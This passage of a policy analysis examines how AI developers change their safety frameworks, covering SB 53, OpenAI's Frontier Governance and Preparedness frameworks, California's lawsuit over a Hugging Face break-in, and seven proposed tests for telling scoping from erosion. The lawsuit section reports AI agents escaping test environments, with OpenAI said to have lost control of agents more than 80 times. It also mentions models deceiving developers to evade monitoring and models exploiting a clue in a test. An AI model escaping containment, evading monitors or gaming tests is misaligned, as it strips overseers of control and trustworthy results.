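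California still has to decide how to do much of the checking. The report leaves open how detailed frameworks should be, which could determine whether SB 53 covers retired tests. If frameworks had to name each blocking test and its threshold, dropping a test would change the framework and probably trigger the 30-day rule. But companies would then have to publish a justification whenever they replaced a saturated test, and some might keep poor tests to avoid doing so. A separate public list of blocking tests, updated with each release, would avoid most of that problem.

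Ziosi and her co-authors also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. They support the law but say further action should follow it. The report discloses that some of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

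A company can also keep its legal commitments in one document and its more ambitious ones in another. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which it said includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

The Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework cover different hazards. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, about a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. It also groups nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI had moved to a Research Category, with chemical and biological ones. Its four main hazards match those in METR's version of the EU Code, which suggests that European requirements brought manipulation back. The change restores some attention to manipulation, but not necessarily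 the old block on releasing a model rated "high" for persuasion.

The Preparedness Framework also sets a higher threshold for harm than California law does. An incident that killed 100 people would fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm but could count as catastrophic under the law.

OpenAI doesn't say outright in its announcement which document SB 53 obliges it to follow. The Frontier Governance Framework is the stronger candidate, because OpenAI describes it as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework also fits that description. The Midas Project based its complaint on the Preparedness Framework, three months before the Frontier Governance Framework existed.

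The difference matters because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If only the Frontier Governance Framework is binding, OpenAI could remove the halt at Critical from the Preparedness Framework without justifying the change under SB 53. It still couldn't mislead people about the change, because the ban on false or misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company may be more willing to make ambitious promises if it can't be fined for missing them. But readers need to know which promises are binding, and OpenAI could tell them in one sentence.

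### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's most serious legal action so far over OpenAI's safety practices relies at least partly on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, the state sued the company over the break-in at Hugging Face. The cover page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

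The state comes closest to alleging a framework violation when it says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. "Internal policies" could mean the Preparedness Framework, unpublished rules for running tests, or both. The state also says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. It alleges the company then missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

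The state has yet to prove its case. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces. This response doesn't address the claim that OpenAI told the public its testing was safer than it was, though it may be a fair point about how hard these models are to control.

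SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the whole case. KQED reports that the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in, because the reporting duty mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The duty also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED takes this exception to include OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

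The older laws also offer a stronger remedy than SB 53, which provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework. California is asking for an injunction, so a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. If the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies could also be liable for safety promises in blog posts and system cards, which is where OpenAI announced its blocking alignment evaluations.

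## Seven tests for telling scoping from erosion

California can require a company to publish and explain a change to its safety framework, but no official has to decide whether the explanation is adequate. The seven tests below are a proposed way to judge that. No developer or regulator has adopted them as a set, but each draws on an existing practice in medicine, nuclear power or AI. The possible results are "pass", "partly", "fail" and "unclear", where "unclear" means the public record doesn't contain enough information to decide.

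### Timing: did the developer decide before it knew the results?

Medical researchers name a trial's primary endpoint before they see the data, and Evans argues that anyone who changes it should know nothing about the results. An AI developer that wants to drop a test can follow the same rule by making the decision before it has scores for its next model. To check this, an outsider needs to know when the company made the decision and when the people responsible first saw a score from any version of the new model. Early versions count because developers test a model many times during training.

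*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a change at xAI that looks bad on this test. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. The draft wasn't binding, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but readers can't rule out that Grok 4's scores prompted it.

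A company could cheat by writing a case for retiring each test before the scores arrived, then signing whichever case it needed afterward. It couldn't do this if it had to publish each decision the same day.

### Consistency: does the reason also apply to the hazards it kept?

Under 10 CFR 50.69, a nuclear operator has to classify whole systems, so it can't relax the rules only for the parts causing trouble. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a list of every hazard it considered, including the ones it kept, and how it judged each hazard on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including a hazard, but find that neither company explains which criteria the excluded hazards fail.

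Suppose OpenAI dropped persuasion because it is hard to measure. It kept Critical biology, even though it says in the Astra system card that it had difficulty setting thresholds for three of its four tests of that hazard. OpenAI could justify the difference by saying that a new pathogen might kill far more people. That's a good answer, but severity would then be the deciding reason, and OpenAI should say so.

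A developer can game this test by choosing which hazards to drop and then writing criteria to fit. One warning sign is that the criteria never require the developer to keep or add a hazard it would rather leave out. The nuclear rule is better in this respect because it can add to an operator's work as well as reduce it.

### Cover: what can still stop the hazard?

The nuclear rule also requires backup protections to remain after an operator downgrades a part. For an AI hazard, checking this requires a list of the blocking tests before and after the change, with what each one measures and what the developer must do after a bad result. Scores for the old and remaining tests on the same models also help. If a company drops its test for attacks on water plants, its claim that its remaining tests still cover the hazard is fairly credible if its general hacking test has flagged every model that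 the water-plant test flagged.

A company could pad the list with near-copies of one test, which would all miss the same danger. It could also count measures that only work after release, which can't replace a test that would have delayed the release.

### Replay: would past decisions have come out differently?

Readers can judge the CAPRICORN heart trial by its old and new endpoints because the researchers reported both results. A developer can allow the same comparison by applying its old and new rules to several models.

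OpenAI published most of what is needed to do this for its retired biology tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below both old thresholds. It also scored well below the thresholds on the new tests, with 0.30 on protein function and 0.43 on coronavirus cell entry. Astra was below every threshold too, so on these figures the switch didn't change either model's rating.

A replay is weak evidence when no model in it came near a threshold, and a company could exploit this by choosing only models that were far from any threshold. The company should therefore include the model it was testing when it made the change, and repeat the replay with later models.

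### Restoration: what would bring the test back?

Under its accelerated approval rules, the FDA can withdraw a drug if a confirmatory trial fails, and nuclear operators have to review their classifications regularly. A developer that drops a test could likewise publish what finding would make it reconsider, who will look for that finding, and when.

The easiest way to game this test is to name a condition that nobody will measure. OpenAI could promise to restore persuasion to its framework if a model were ever rated "high", but it has stopped publishing persuasion ratings, so outsiders would have little way to tell whether the condition had been met.

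### Independence: did anyone without a stake in the release approve it?

Evans suggests consulting outside experts who have seen none of a trial's data, and a nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval for its method. To apply this test to an AI company, outsiders need to know who approved the change, what the approvers knew about the results, who pays them, and whether they could have refused.

At OpenAI, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule it, a power that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) want removed. Outsiders also can't be sure how OpenAI organises its safety work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

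A company could also present outsiders' advice as approval, hire reviewers who depend on its money, or narrow the reviewers' scope. Stelling and colleagues note that the outside reviews Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy covered whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures had worked.

### Notice: did the developer announce the change with a full list?

Trial registers let readers compare the outcomes researchers planned to measure with the ones they published. The equivalent for a safety framework is a list of every change between two versions, with a reason for each.

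Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision shows why the list has to be complete. It added the threshold for harmful manipulation, but Stelling and colleagues found that the same version weakened several passages without clear justification. The company removed a numerical example (doubling the pace of research) from its threshold for automated AI research and merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify a release partly by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

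A company can publish a full list of changes and still mislead people by burying an important one among dozens of trivial edits or calling it a clarification.

### The eight cases

The table applies the tests to five AI cases and three from other fields. In the row on the Critical level, the change is OpenAI's decision to treat a partial pause as enough and then to release Astra without a published standard for its safeguards.

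| Case | Timing | Consistency | Cover | Replay | Restoration | Independence | Notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, 2025 | Unclear | Fail | Partly | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Leans towards erosion |
| OpenAI retires two biology tests, 2026 | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Partly | Pass | Scoping |
| OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Unclear | Fail | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Fail | Partly | Cannot be judged from the public record |
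| OpenAI and the Critical level, 2026 | Fail | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Partly | Cannot be judged from the public record |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Fail | Fail | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Leans towards erosion |
| Shuttle foam, 2002 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail | Erosion |
| 10 CFR 50.69, from 2004 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Scoping |
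| Aducanumab, 2021 | Fail | Fail | Partly | Fail | Pass | Partly | Partly | Erosion |

**Persuasion.** OpenAI's published persuasion ratings had only reached "medium", so neither the old rule nor the new one would have blocked a release. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company didn't show that the hazard was minor. The change becomes clear erosion if OpenAI releases a model that the old framework would have rated "high" for persuasion.

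Retiring the biology tests doesn't fully pass the timing test because OpenAI doesn't say whether it had set the new thresholds before it began testing Astra. It doesn't fully pass the independence test either, because OpenAI surveyed outside experts about the thresholds but didn't ask them to approve the retirement.

Two private records would probably settle the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The first is the drafts of the framework from spring 2025, which might show whether OpenAI had always meant the safeguards to apply only to autonomous models. If it had, the framework was badly worded, but OpenAI didn't change the requirement. The second is whatever evidence OpenAI's experts used to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company could have met the stricter reading.

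**The Critical level.** OpenAI disclosed the finding within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. This isn't erosion if the protections it then added are good enough, even though OpenAI decided what counted as good enough after it knew the result. If they aren't, this is the most serious case in the table.

**Anthropic's version 3.0.** Replaying Anthropic's earlier release decisions under the new policy would change none of them. The difference appeared in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research but no longer had to provide the stronger security that version 2.2 would have required. Some parts of the revision might count as scoping if Anthropic explained them better. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have dropped nuclear and radiological risks because it now thinks they are unlikely to lead to catastrophe,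 which would be a legitimate reason if it gave evidence.

A replay is misleading in the shuttle foam case because NASA had already flown with unresolved foam anomalies. A replay will always make removing a rule look harmless if managers have already stopped enforcing it.

The **aducanumab** case passes the restoration test because the FDA required a confirmatory trial, although Biogen never finished it. Lecanemab's later results don't change the verdict, which depends on what the FDA knew in 2021.

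### Which tests matter most

Counting how many of the seven tests a change passes is a poor way to judge it. A developer could announce a change early and openly, apply its criteria evenly, get outside approval and promise to reconsider, and still have removed the only evaluation for a serious hazard.

The cover test should count most, because erosion means losing protection. If a severe hazard has no blocking test left and no equally strong safeguard, readers should treat the change as erosion until the developer shows that the hazard is minor. The replay test should come next, because a company can write persuasive reasons for almost any change but has much less room to argue about whether a particular model would have been held back.

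The timing and independence tests mainly affect how far to trust the company's account. That trust matters a great deal when the results of the cover and replay tests are unclear, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, and much less when anyone can check the scores. The consistency test helps to spot a pretext. The restoration test matters most when a company drops a hazard because the danger seems far off, since that judgement may be right one year and wrong the next.

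Notice of a change makes the other tests possible but is worth little by itself. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an example of a change that came with extensive public reasoning. That reasoning helps readers argue about the change, but it doesn't protect anyone if a model turns out to be dangerous.

A late change can still be right. Some faults only show up in the results, like the clue that models found in OpenAI's protein-binding test, and saturation only shows once models score very highly. The safest approach is to judge the current model by the old rule and apply the new rule from the next model onwards. If the old test is too broken to use, the developer can treat the model as dangerous until a replacement test is ready.

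OpenAI will soon face this problem with its whole framework. Constantin reports that the finding about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face prompted the rewrite, so any new rule for Critical models will fail the timing test, whatever it contains. A published standard would still be better than none, and OpenAI could make the new one easier to trust by assessing Astra against both it and the 2025 text.

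### How others grade safety frameworks

Several groups have published methods for comparing safety frameworks. These methods grade a whole framework or company, while the seven tests apply to a single change.

METR lists which of nine common elements appear in each of twelve companies' frameworks and quotes the relevant passages. Nine of the frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve describe how the company will update its policy. This shows well what a company has promised, but METR gives no grades, so a weak promise and a strong one both count as present.

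In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, such as whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, how hard the commitments are to meet, and whether outsiders scrutinise it. They suggest producing the grades through a survey of experts, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again), or an audit with access to confidential information. They didn't grade any real company, and they admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. An audit would be the best way to apply this section's tests of timing and independence, because those depend most on private records.

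Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for any score they disagree with. But they scored whether a commitment was written down, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

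The Future of Life Institute assesses what companies do as well as what their documents say. Seven experts gave nine companies letter grades, based on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a result as they can with SaferAI's.

The two methods can rank companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while the institute's reviewers gave Meta's a C− and Google DeepMind's a C. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit written commitments, since Google DeepMind uses more discretionary wording.

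A good overall grade can also hide a bad change, because a framework can get weaker and remain better than the others. In July 2026, five months after Anthropic dropped its implied pause, the institute's reviewers still gave the company's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B−, but their report urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

### Objections to the tests

**Strict tests could discourage companies from making commitments.** A company that gets criticised whenever it narrows a promise may decide to promise less, or to write "may" where it would have written "will". A company without a framework can't fail any of the seven tests, and the Future of Life Institute found that four of the nine companies it assessed had none: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Readers should therefore use the tests alongside an overall grade, so that a company that makes ambitious commitments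 and partly retreats from them doesn't look worse than one that never made any.

The seven tests also allow companies to change their minds. OpenAI did well on them when it replaced two biology evaluations. A developer that is unsure about a new evaluation could announce at the start that it can block releases for 18 months and will then be reviewed. Retiring it on schedule would be much easier to defend than dropping it after a bad score.

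**Hindsight could distort the verdicts.** People study the foam decision because Columbia was lost, and they might have judged it less harshly if the shuttle had landed safely. But most of the verdict on that decision rests on what managers could have known in October 2002, before the accident, about earlier foam losses from the same ramp.

The objection applies more strongly to the choice of cases. Most of them became well known because something went wrong or somebody complained, so they can't show how often a change that fails the tests leads to harm. The verdict on version 3.0 also relies partly on events nine months later. A fairer trial would use a large sample of changes, including many that nobody noticed, and hide the company's name and the outcome from the graders. If changes that failed on cover or replay were followed by more incidents than the rest, the tests would deserve more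 confidence. Until someone runs such a trial, the tests are only a reasoned guess at what matters.

**Outsiders often lack the records.** Five of the 35 results for the AI cases are "unclear", compared with one of 21 for the other cases, and several more rely on the company's own account. The Future of Life Institute also can't verify what companies tell it, and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

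"Unclear" shouldn't count as a fail, because a company may have careful internal procedures that it doesn't describe in public. But the company is asking people to accept less testing, and it usually holds the missing record, so it is reasonable to expect it to produce the evidence. It needn't publish everything, because an outside auditor could confirm the date of a decision, or check which scores the decision-makers had seen, without revealing any test questions. METR's review of confidential evidence at Anthropic suggests that such checks are practical. If the hazard is severe, a company that refuses even these checks should keep the old test in force.
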